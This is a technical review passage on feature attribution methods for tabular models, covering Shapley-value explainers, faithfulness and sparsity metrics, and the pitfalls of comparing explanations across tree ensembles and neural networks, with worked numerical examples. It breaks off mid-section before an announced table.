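# Faithfulness and sparsity of feature attributions across tree ensembles, MLPs and LSTMs on tabular data

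## Model families for tabular data and how their predictions are explained

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a loan application, a patient or a card payment, and each column, or feature, holds one attribute of the case. Tables often mix numerical and categorical features. A trained model turns a row into a prediction, such as the probability that an applicant will default. A feature attribution gives each column a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. Attribution methods are "post hoc" when applied after the model is trained.

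Lenders can use lists of feature scores to meet a legal requirement. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to tell a declined applicant the main factors behind the decision, as Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues at the card company Discover note in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). For this purpose a list must be faithful, meaning that the scores reflect what the model computes, whether or not the model is right. It also helps if the list is sparse, with most of the total score on a few columns, because an applicant learns little from a letter that gives forty reasons. A lender that replaces one kind of model with another cannot assume that the new lists will be as faithful or as sparse.

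### Four kinds of model

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and sends the row left or right, until the row reaches a leaf that holds a number. The tree cuts the space of possible rows into boxes and gives every row in a box the same output. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random resample of the training rows and with a random choice of candidate features at each split, and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier trees combined, and sums their outputs. For classification, a logistic function converts this sum into a probability. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations of gradient boosting.

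A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a feed-forward neural network in which every unit of the first layer receives every feature. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the prediction. Training adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent.

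A long short-term memory network (LSTM) takes a sequence of rows, such as one customer's last twenty payments in order. It carries two vectors from row to row, a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$. From the new row and the previous hidden state it computes a candidate update $\tilde c_t$ and three "gates", which are vectors with entries between 0 and 1:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

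Here $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. Where the forget gate $f_t$ is close to 1 and the input gate $i_t$ is close to 0, the previous cell state carries over almost unchanged. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. An output layer turns the last hidden state into the prediction, which may therefore depend on a value many rows back.

The families are now close in accuracy. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker et al., 2025) found that, on 51 datasets, the best neural networks match or beat boosted trees when each model is carefully tuned and averaged over several of its tuned versions. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) compared models at default settings on 1,815 smaller datasets. The best boosted tree came first on 31.6% of them, the best ordinary neural network on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a foundation model pretrained on millions of synthetic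 tables, on 34.5%. A plain two-layer MLP performed poorly. *Beyond IID* (2026), which used 142 datasets, found that foundation models do better on small tables, while tuned trees and neural networks do better when there are more than 100,000 training rows or when the test rows belong to groups, such as hospitals, that are absent from training. None of these benchmarks includes an LSTM.

### The Shapley value

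Most of the explainers in use on tables compute or approximate the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a prediction, the players are the features. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

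$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already known. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. So the Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orderings. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out, it is the only rule with all four of these properties: the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores.

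Take a model with three features whose output $f$ is 1 if $x_1=x_2=1$ and otherwise 0. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coins and the model makes no use of $x_3$, an unrelated third column. With nothing known, the average output is 1/4. Consider the row where $x_1=x_2=1$ and the output is 1. For $x_1$ there are four sets of features that may already be known:

| Already known | Weight | Output without $x_1$ | Output with $x_1$ | Weight × change |
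|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| $x_2$ | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/12 |
| $x_3$ | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/24 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |

The last column adds up to 3/8. By symmetry $x_2$ also gets 3/8, and $x_3$ gets 0. The total is 3/4, which is the output of 1 minus the starting average of 1/4.

The scores explain a single prediction and change from row to row. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ the output is 0, and the same arithmetic gives +1/8 to $x_1$ and −3/8 to $x_2$. The first coin raised the expected output, and the second lowered it by more.

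### When a feature is unknown

A model needs a value in every column, so the formula requires a rule for what $v(S)$ means when some columns are unknown. This rule is called the value function, and three versions are in common use.

The marginal value function, also called interventional, keeps the known features at their values in the row and fills the unknown ones from other rows, ignoring any relation between the two groups:

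$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. In practice the explainer averages over a sample of rows called the background data. The conditional value function, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, averages the model's output only over rows that agree with the known features. If the known feature is a high income, the unknown features take values typical of people with high incomes.

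The path-dependent value function exists only for trees. It sends the row down the tree as usual at splits on known features. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

With independent features, as in the coin example, the three rules agree. If $x_3$ always equals $x_1$ but the model still ignores it, the marginal scores for the row of ones remain 3/8, 3/8 and 0. Under the conditional rule, knowing $x_3$ also reveals $x_1$, so the scores become 1/6 for $x_1$, 5/12 for $x_2$ and 1/6 for $x_3$, and the unused feature $x_3$ has the same score as $x_1$, which the model uses. Under the path-dependent rule, a tree that splits on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$ again yields 3/8, 3/8 and 0. An unused feature is guaranteed a path-dependent score of zero only if no tree in the ensemble splits on it. If several trees split on it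 and their effects cancel in the sum, its score can be nonzero.

Researchers disagree about whether the marginal or the conditional rule is better. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue for the conditional rule as the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prefer the marginal rule, following a causal argument by Janzing and colleagues. The marginal rule may score features using the model's output on impossible rows, such as a pregnant man. The conditional rule avoids such rows but requires estimating a conditional distribution for every subset of columns, which is hard. The choice depends largely on the purpose. If the aim is to describe the model, a column that the model ignores should score zero, and only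 the marginal rule ensures this regardless of how the columns are correlated. If the aim is to learn what the data reveal about the outcome, a good proxy for $x_1$ deserves some credit.

The path-dependent rule has a problem of its own, and the coins show it too. Drop $x_3$ and let the two remaining coins be correlated, so that both show 1 with probability 0.4, both show 0 with probability 0.4, and each mixed result has probability 0.1. The average output is 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to divide between the features at $x_1=x_2=1$. Suppose a tree splits on $x_1$ first. If only $x_1$ is known, the row goes down the branch for $x_1=1$, where 80% of the training rows have $x_2=1$, and the value is 0.8. If only $x_2$ is known, half of the weight goes down each side of the first split, and the value is 0.5. The scores are then

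$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0.4)+(1-0.5)\bigr]=0.45,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.4)+(1-0.8)\bigr]=0.15$$

A tree that first splits on $x_2$ computes the same function, and its scores are 0.15 and 0.45. For either tree, the marginal and conditional rules both give each feature 0.3.

Filom and colleagues constructed two trees with identical outputs and nearly the same quality of splits for which the path-dependent scores rank different features first over a sizeable part of the data. Liu and colleagues proved that, when features are correlated, these scores need not converge to the marginal Shapley values even with unlimited background rows. The scores do not estimate the conditional Shapley values either, although Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) described the method that way when they introduced it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. In the example,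 the true conditional average given only $x_2$ is 0.8, but the tree's recursion returns 0.5.

### How the explainers work

Applying the Shapley formula directly requires a separate pass through the trees for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. **TreeSHAP**, the algorithm from that 2018 paper, goes through each tree once and records, on the way down, what share of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves, depth $D$ and $M$ features, this cuts the running time from order $TL2^M$ to order $TLD^2$. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

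That version uses the path-dependent rule and computes it exactly, without sampling, so repeated runs return the same values. A second version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses the marginal rule. It is exact for the background rows the user supplies, but those rows are a sample, and the resulting mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of rows. Running time increases with the number of rows, and Filom and colleagues cite a recommendation of 100 to 1,000 rows in the software's documentation.

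Studies that report using "TreeSHAP" may have used different versions of it. When Lundberg, Erion and colleagues published *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), their software used the path-dependent version by default. By 2023, Filom and colleagues described the interventional version as the default, while Liu and colleagues report that the versions in XGBoost and LightGBM are path-dependent.

**KernelSHAP** works on any model, because it needs nothing but the model's outputs. It switches subsets of features on and off, records the output each time and fits a linear function to the results, with one coefficient per feature. The fit is a weighted least-squares regression in which a subset of $k$ features out of $d$ has the weight

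$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fit has to match the output exactly at those two. With these weights and all $2^d$ subsets, the coefficients are the Shapley values. Thirty columns make more than a billion subsets, and each subset needs one run of the model for every background row. KernelSHAP therefore samples subsets, and its scores vary somewhat from run to run. It usually applies the marginal rule to unknown features. Lundberg and colleagues estimated in 2019 that, for a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, model-agnostic methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce explanations with low sampling noise.

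**LIME** is also model-agnostic but does not aim at Shapley values. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a method that generates altered copies of the row, gets the model's output for each, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to copies close to the original. For tables, the altered values come from a replacement distribution. Before the final fit, LIME keeps only $K$ features, a number the user chooses, and the fitted coefficients are the explanation. The explanation is approximate because LIME samples and because a linear model may fit the original model badly even near the row. With $K=5$, an explanation has at most five non-zero scores whatever the model, so counting non-zeros to measure sparsity would reflect the choice of $K$ and not the model.

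**Expected Gradients** and **DeepSHAP** are the usual choices for neural networks, where gradients are cheap. Expected Gradients picks a background row $x'$, picks a random point on the straight line between $x'$ and the row $x$, and multiplies the slope of the model there by the distance travelled in each feature. The average over many such draws is the score:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\right]$$

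With enough draws, the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the background. Software also offers the method as GradientSHAP. It does not work on trees because their output is constant within each region, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

DeepSHAP compares the network's activations for the row being explained with those for a background row, and passes the difference in output back layer by layer to the input features. At a ReLU unit, it uses the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input. It then averages the scores over the background rows. These scores also add up to the difference between the model's output for the row and its average output over the background rows.

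Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP attributions can sum to the change in a network's output without being Shapley values. Consider a network with a single unit, $\text{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1)$, at the row $(1,1)$ with the background row $(0,0)$. The output rises from 0 to 2. The Shapley values are 1/2 for $x_1$ and 3/2 for $x_2$, because changing $x_1$ first leaves the output at 0, while changing it after $x_2$ adds 1. Expected Gradients gives 2/3 and 4/3, because the unit is active for the last two-thirds of the straight line between the rows, where the gradients are 1 and 2. DeepSHAP divides the change in the unit's output, 2, by the change in its input, 3, and multiplies this ratio by each feature's contribution to the input change, which also gives 2/3 and 4/3. Sarpong and Commey list DeepSHAP as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single background row, but this unit is a counterexample.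 They call it a heuristic for more complex architectures. An LSTM is one of these because its gates multiply signals together, and the explainer must also score every column at every step of the sequence.

### Each family has its own explainer

In practice, people explain tree ensembles with TreeSHAP, which is fast and free of sampling noise, and neural networks with Expected Gradients or DeepSHAP, since TreeSHAP does not apply to them. KernelSHAP and LIME work for both but are slow and noisy. The choice of explainer matters a good deal even when the model stays the same. Sarpong and Commey cite measurements by Krishna and colleagues on six attribution methods and four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). Comparing a tree ensemble under one explainer with a network under another therefore mixes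 differences between the models with differences between the explainers.

Explaining two models with different attribution methods can make their explanations differ even when their predictions are identical. In the correlated coins example, the network $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ gives the same output as the tree on all four possible rows. At $x_1=x_2=1$, KernelSHAP with every subset and Expected Gradients both give the network's features 0.3 each, because the two features are interchangeable. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the tree's features 0.45 and 0.15. The top feature has 75% of the total for the tree and 50% for the network, so the tree's explanation looks sparser. This difference comes from the attribution method, since interventional TreeSHAP with the same background rows as for the network also gives the tree's features 0.3 each.

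## How faithfulness and sparsity are measured, and when scores can be compared between families

A study comparing explanations across model families needs separate scores for how faithful and how sparse an attribution is. Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas, and papers often use the same name for different quantities, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022).

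Most faithfulness measures alter some columns of a row and record how the model's output changes. We can write them using the value function $v(S)$. As before, $v(N)$ is the output for the full row, $v(N\setminus S)$ is the output after background values replace the columns in $S$, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the average output over the background data.

### Comparing the scores with changes in output

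Faithfulness correlation checks whether the columns with high scores are the ones that move the output. The tester draws many random sets $S$ of a fixed size, replaces the columns in each set with background values, and correlates the drop in output with the set's total score:

$$\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\Bigr)$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. Some versions replace one column at a time or correlate ranks instead of values. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) identifies a closely related metric, the Faithfulness Estimate, as well suited to tabular classifiers.

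Correlation ignores the overall scale of the scores. The model from the coin example outputs 1 only if $x_1=x_2=1$. For a row of ones and a single background row of zeros, the Shapley values are 1/2 for $x_1$, 1/2 for $x_2$ and 0 for an unused third column, $x_3$. Replacing $x_1$ or $x_2$ with its background value lowers the output by 1, and replacing $x_3$ changes nothing. The one-column correlation is therefore 1, although each drop is twice the score.

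Infidelity takes size into account. The tester applies random changes $I$ to the row and averages the squared gap between the predicted and the actual change in output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Lower infidelity is better. If $I$ moves one randomly chosen column from 1 to 0 in the example, the infidelity of the Shapley values is $(1/4+1/4+0)/3=1/6$. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 would have zero infidelity, but they add up to 2 while the output is only 1. When columns interact, there may be no set of scores that both has zero infidelity and adds up to the output. The formula also treats scores as slopes, since it multiplies each one by the distance the column moved. A Shapley value is an amount of output, so the tester first needs to divide it by the distance between the row and the background value (here 1).

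LIME's explanation is itself a small linear model, and the tester can compare it with the original model directly. The local surrogate error, also called fidelity error, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[(w\cdot z-f(z))^2\bigr]$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the linear model and $D$ is a distribution of rows near $x$. The tester chooses how far $D$ spreads, and the error depends on that choice. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compared LIME with methods that force the linear model to give the right output at the row itself, $w\cdot x=f(x)$. LIME sometimes had the lower surrogate error, and their measurements traced this advantage to its freedom to miss $f(x)$. A linear model can thus fit the neighbourhood of a loan applicant well and still give the wrong score for the applicant.

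### Replacing the top columns

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking of the columns. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ columns with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comp}_k=v(N)-v(N\setminus T_k),\qquad \text{suff}_k=v(N)-v(T_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when background values replace the top $k$ columns, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when background values replace all the other columns, and lower is better. Some authors take absolute differences, because replacing a column that has a negative score raises the output. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop over several values of $k$. Prediction gap on important features (PGI) and prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) are variants that perturb the columns at random.

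The two measures can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Suppose a small decision tree outputs 0.8 if $x_1=x_3=1$, otherwise 0.5 if $x_2=1$, and otherwise 0. For the row of ones, with zeros as the background, one explanation puts $x_1$ first and another puts $x_2$ first:

| Top column | Output without it | Output with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
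| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The explanation that starts with $x_1$ scores better on comprehensiveness, and the one that starts with $x_2$ scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" does not specify what an explanation means. A list of columns may mean that the output depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it, and the choice between these meanings has to depend on how the list is used.

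Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study the letter that a US lender sends to a declined applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related columns into factors, computing Shapley values for the log-odds of default relative to the profile of an approved applicant, and naming the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for letters with a fixed number of reasons, this procedure ranks the possible letters in the same order as a form of faithfulness correlation that draws its sets with the same weights as KernelSHAP. This result does not establish whether that ranking is the right one for a loan applicant.

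### Normalised scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the model as well as on the explanation. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) held the explanation fixed and varied the model. The explanations were words that human annotators had marked as evidence in six text datasets, and the models were logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM and the language model RoBERTa. In five of the six datasets, sufficiency was worse for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or the random forest. Comprehensiveness was better for the stronger models.

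Carton and colleagues therefore divide by the "null difference", the gap between the output for the full input and the output for an empty one. In the notation used here,

$$\text{normcomp}_k=\frac{\text{comp}_k}{v(N)-v(\emptyset)},\qquad \text{normsuff}_k=1-\frac{\text{suff}_k}{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}$$

After clipping, both normalised scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Normalisation matters most when a model favours one class. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so the nearly empty explanations for that class had high raw sufficiency. Their normalised sufficiency was low because they were barely more informative than no words at all.

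Dividing by the null difference does not remove every effect of the model on the score. Compare a model that outputs 1 only if all four of its columns are 1 with a model that outputs 1 if any of them is. For the row of ones and a background of zeros, the null difference is 1 for both. In the "all" model, replacing any column takes the output to 0, so normalised comprehensiveness is 1 for every ranking and every $k$. In the "any" model, it is 0 for every ranking up to $k=3$. In both models, a random ranking would score the same as a perfect one. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses similar toy models to show that the lowest and highest AOPC a model allows depend on its inner workings, so comparisons between models can mislead. It proposes rescaling scores by each model's own limits, which takes a lot of computation.

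### Predicting the model from its explanation

Another way to test an explanation is to see how well it lets someone predict the model. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define consistency as the probability that a row has the same predicted label as another row with the same explanation. This equals the accuracy of a decoder that sees only the explanation and draws a label at random from the rows that share it. (They also define a "sufficiency", which is the probability that other rows to which the explanation applies get the same label, and which is different from the sufficiency above.)

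They prove that SHAP has perfect consistency and that LIME does not. The proof for SHAP uses only the fact that its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so anyone can recover the output from their sum. Shuffling the scores among the columns would leave that sum unchanged, so this kind of consistency does not show that the credit went to the right columns. Sarpong and Commey note that explainers whose scores add up by construction trivially pass any test of the total.

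Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations on rows that the explainer has not seen. For each column $j$, they sort the training rows into 20 bins by the column's value and average the SHAP or LIME scores in each bin. This gives a curve $\hat c_j$ of score against value. For a new row, they read off each curve and add the readings to a constant:

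$$g(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j \hat c_j(x_j)$$

Explanation quality is the $R^2$ of $g$ against the model's output on held-out rows, which is 1 if $g$ reproduces the output exactly and 0 if it does no better than the average output. The study covered 13 real tables and four kinds of model: random forests, gradient boosting, MLPs and support vector machines. SHAP scored 0.80 on average and LIME 0.54. Shuffling the values along each curve lowered SHAP's score to −0.42, so the measure responds to the content of the explanation.

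They also report SHAP results by family, for a variant that fits one coefficient per curve. The $R^2$ on these tables was similar across families, at 0.81 for gradient boosting, 0.86 for random forests and 0.84 for MLPs. But a sum of one-column curves cannot express interactions, so a family that learns stronger interactions will score lower even if every Shapley value is exact. Selbæk and Hammer propose a reference for this, the $R^2$ of the sum of the model's partial dependence curves. Each curve gives the average prediction as one column takes each of its values and the others keep the values they have in the data. They prove that this sum is the best possible additive summary when the columns are independent. On the real tables, 48% of the other explainers' scores were above this reference, so it is not a reliable upper limit when columns are correlated.

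### Measures of sparsity

Sparsity measures usually ignore the signs of the scores and work with shares, $p_i=|\phi_i|/\sum_j|\phi_j|$. The simplest are the number of exact zeros and the share of the top $k$ columns. Entropy and the Gini index use the whole vector:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i,\qquad G=\frac{2}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}i\,p_{(i)}-\frac{d+1}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of columns and $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(d)}$ are the shares in increasing order. A sparse attribution has low entropy and a high Gini index. For two attributions over four columns:

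| Measure | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros | 2 | 0 |
| Share of the top two | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Entropy | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| Entropy divided by ln 4 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Gini index | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Entropy is highest, at $\ln d$, when all shares are equal. This maximum is 1.39 for four columns and 3.69 for forty, so comparing tables of different widths requires dividing entropy by $\ln d$. The normalised entropy then depends on columns that the model ignores. If a four-column table gains 36 unused columns while the model and its attribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) stay the same, the entropy remains 1.28, but the normalised entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.35 and the Gini index rises from 0.25 to 0.93.

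Encoding has a similar effect. A gradient-boosting library may take a categorical feature as one column, while a network usually needs a 0/1 column for each category. If two features have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, splitting the first into seven columns with 0.1 each raises the entropy from 0.61 to 1.97. Counts of exact zeros are also unreliable, because KernelSHAP's sampling noise can give a small nonzero score to a column that the model does not use.

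Effective complexity, which combines sparsity with a check on the model, is the smallest number of top columns that keep the expected error in the output below a chosen tolerance while the other columns vary. The other sparsity measures depend only on the attribution scores, and damage to an explanation can improve them. Selbæk and Hammer made damaged versions of an explanation, some by adding known amounts of noise to its curves and one by shuffling the curves, and checked whether each measure rated the intact version higher. Chance is 50%. Faithfulness correlation was right 98% of the time and their own $R^2$ 97%. The Gini index was right 35% of the time and entropy 32%, because noise tends to inflate a few columns and so concentrates the scores. Infidelity was right 74% of the time overall but only 35% of the time against the shuffled curves, which keep the same set of values. The damaged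 versions were built from the same kind of curves that their own measure uses, which may favour it. Even so, a faithfulness measure should not rate a shuffled explanation above the intact one. Entropy and Gini are not meant to measure faithfulness, but a reader who takes "sparser" to mean "better" will often choose the damaged explanation.

The usual measures of agreement between two attributions, for instance before and after retraining, are Spearman rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap. The correlation is 1 when both attributions rank all the columns alike, and the overlap is the number of columns that appear in both top-$k$ lists. Max-sensitivity measures stability under input noise as the largest change in the scores within a small radius $r$ of the row, $\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$.

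### Top-k scores are low for dense models

Comprehensiveness at a fixed $k$ depends on sparsity as well as faithfulness. Suppose a linear model has 445 columns that contribute equally to the output for some row, and the explainer returns those contributions exactly. Replacing the top ten columns removes $10/445$ of the total contribution, so normalised comprehensiveness at $k=10$ is about 0.02, as is normalised sufficiency. For a model of the same width that uses only ten columns, an exact explanation scores 1 on both. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, and their scores differ only because the models use different numbers of columns. If trees use fewer columns than networks, that alone will make tree explanations look more faithful on these measures.

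Comparing with a random ranking does not separate the two properties either. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by that of a random baseline, so values above 1 are better than random. In the 445-column example, a random ranking scores $10/445$ on average on both models, so the ratio is 1 for the dense model and 44.5 for the ten-column model.

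Dividing comprehensiveness by the highest value that any ten columns could achieve gives 1 for both models. This maximum is easy to find for a linear model, because the ten columns with the largest contributions achieve it. With interactions, the tester would have to search more than $10^{19}$ sets of ten columns. Faithfulness correlation does not use a fixed top $k$, but it is undefined for the dense model because every set of a given size has the same total attribution score. If the contributions were almost equal, small errors in them would dominate the correlation.

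### Probabilities saturate

Raw comprehensiveness tends to be lower, and sufficiency better, for whichever family makes more confident predictions. This happens because a classifier's probability is a logistic function of its log-odds, or logit, and this function is nearly flat at both ends. If replacing the top columns lowers the logit from 8 to 5, the probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.9933, and comprehensiveness is only 0.006. If it lowers the logit from 1 to −2, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12, and comprehensiveness is 0.61. Dividing by the null difference does not remove this effect. If the empty row has a logit of 0, the drop from 8 to 5 is 38% of the null difference on the logit scale but 1.3% on the probability scale.

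The scale also changes how sparse an attribution looks. Suppose a model's logit is −2 for the background, $x_1$ adds 4, and $x_2$ adds 1. Their shares of the attribution are 80% and 20% on the logit scale, but 87% and 13% when Shapley values are computed for the probability.

A random forest's logit is infinite when all its trees send a row to leaves that contain only one class, the same in every tree, because the forest's probability is then exactly 0 or 1. The analyst has to clip such probabilities, and the choice of clipping point can determine the results. Selbæk and Hammer found a dataset where 60% of predictions were saturated and the reference $R^2$ was −2.11 purely because of the clip, so they worked on the probability scale. They also warn that for scikit-learn classifiers, TreeSHAP explains the probability rather than the logit, so its scores do not add up to the logit. Boosted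 trees avoid infinite logits because they add up their outputs on the logit scale.

### Replaced values create unfamiliar rows

Faithfulness tests that replace column values can create impossible rows, as the marginal value function can. The model wasn't trained on rows like these, so its output on them is weak evidence of how it treats real cases. The replacement value also matters, because zero is the mean of a standardised column but represents a newborn in a column of raw ages.

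On such rows, a tree's output stays within the range it learned because every row falls into one of its leaves, while an MLP with ReLU units continues along a straight line and can give values far outside that range. Selbæk and Hammer generated tables in which every pair of columns had a correlation of 0.85, computed partial dependence curves, and added them up. The sums reproduced the models' predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.89 for gradient boosting and 0.91 for random forests, but only 0.54 for MLPs. Fitting one coefficient per curve brought all the models to between 0.80 and 0.95. Much of the networks' error was therefore in the size of the curves. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that extrapolation caused the gap between trees and MLPs but did not test this directly.

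The problem affects tests of faithfulness as well as explainers. *AttributionLab* (2023) used image networks built to have known correct attributions. When the replacement values were absent from the training data, the rankings from insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove pixels in order of their scores, deviated substantially from the correct ranking. A low comprehensiveness score for an MLP may therefore come from a poor explanation or from the model responding oddly to a row unlike its training data. ROAR avoids such rows by retraining the model without the top-ranked columns, but the result then describes the new model, not the one that made the prediction.

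### Small changes to a step function

Infidelity and max-sensitivity often use small random changes to the row. Selbæk and Hammer, for example, followed the original papers in using noise of 0.2 standard deviations for infidelity. A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so a change of this size may leave the output unchanged or make it jump.

Suppose a tree has one split and outputs 1 if $x>0.5$ and 0 otherwise, with $x$ in standard deviations. At $x=1.5$, the noise almost never pushes $x$ below the threshold, so the output stays the same. The attribution with the lowest infidelity then gives a score of zero to the only column the tree uses. At $x=0.6$, about 31% of the noisy rows cross the threshold, and the output falls by 1 each time. The column decides the prediction in both rows, but the scores that minimize infidelity would be very different. For a network whose output rises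 smoothly from 0 to 1, the change in output would vary gradually with $x$.

A tree's Shapley values also stay constant until one of the row's values crosses a threshold, and then they jump. Max-sensitivity with a small radius is therefore zero for many rows and large for a few, so a comparison with a network depends on how many rows lie near a threshold. This is less of a problem for large ensembles, because the combined output of hundreds of trees with different thresholds changes more gradually. Replacing a column with values from the background data, instead of adding small noise, makes the test more likely to cross the thresholds that matter.

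### Conditions for a like-for-like comparison

Both models should see the same columns. If the network needs separate columns for the categories of a feature, the analyst can sum their signed scores before computing entropy, Gini or a top-$k$ list. Both explanations should use the same output scale, either probabilities or logits, and a study that uses logits should report the fraction of predictions it clipped.

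The explainers should use the same value function and the same background rows. Interventional TreeSHAP on the trees and KernelSHAP on the network meet this condition, provided KernelSHAP uses enough samples to keep its noise small. The choice of background changes what the attributions explain. Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation of the US rule on credit notices gives two examples of a benchmark: the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average among all applicants. The first is used to explain why an applicant missed the cut-off, and the second why the applicant differs from the typical one. If the trees used one benchmark and the network used the other, their attributions would explain different things.

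Each model also needs its own random-ranking control, because any list of columns might get a score that looks high. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes such a control for a rank-correlation measure of faithfulness. SHAP scored 0.63 on California house prices and 0.29 on wine quality, while random attributions scored about 0. Without the control, 0.29 would be hard to interpret. The control does not correct for dense models, so comprehensiveness should cover a range of $k$, not a single value.

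A study should report faithfulness and sparsity together for the same rows. Low entropy suggests that the model itself relies on few columns for those rows if the faithfulness correlation is high, but points to a damaged explanation if the correlation is low.

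## Why tree ensembles tend to give sparser attributions than neural networks

A decision tree can leave out a column entirely, but an MLP almost never does. Each split in a tree tests one column, so a column that no split tests has no effect on the output. In an MLP, every column is connected to every unit of the first layer by a weight that starts at a random non-zero value. A column has no effect only if all of its weights reach exactly zero or their effects cancel in the later layers.

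This difference carries over to Shapley values. A column that no tree splits on scores exactly zero under both the marginal and the path-dependent rules. Shapley values also add up across trees, so a column gets credit only from the trees that split on it. There is no such guarantee for an MLP, and an exact explainer will usually give every column a nonzero score, however small.

### Columns off the row's path

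Under the marginal and path-dependent rules, columns off the row's own path can get credit, though people sometimes claim otherwise. Suppose a tree splits on $x_1$ at the root, on $x_2$ in the left branch and on $x_3$ in the right branch, and the three columns are independent fair coins. If $x_1=0$, the tree outputs −1 for $x_2=0$ and +1 for $x_2=1$. If $x_1=1$, it outputs −1 for $x_3=0$ and +1 for $x_3=1$.

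The row $(0,0,1)$ goes left and gets −1, and the tree never tests its $x_3$. The middle column of this table gives the value function for each set of known columns:

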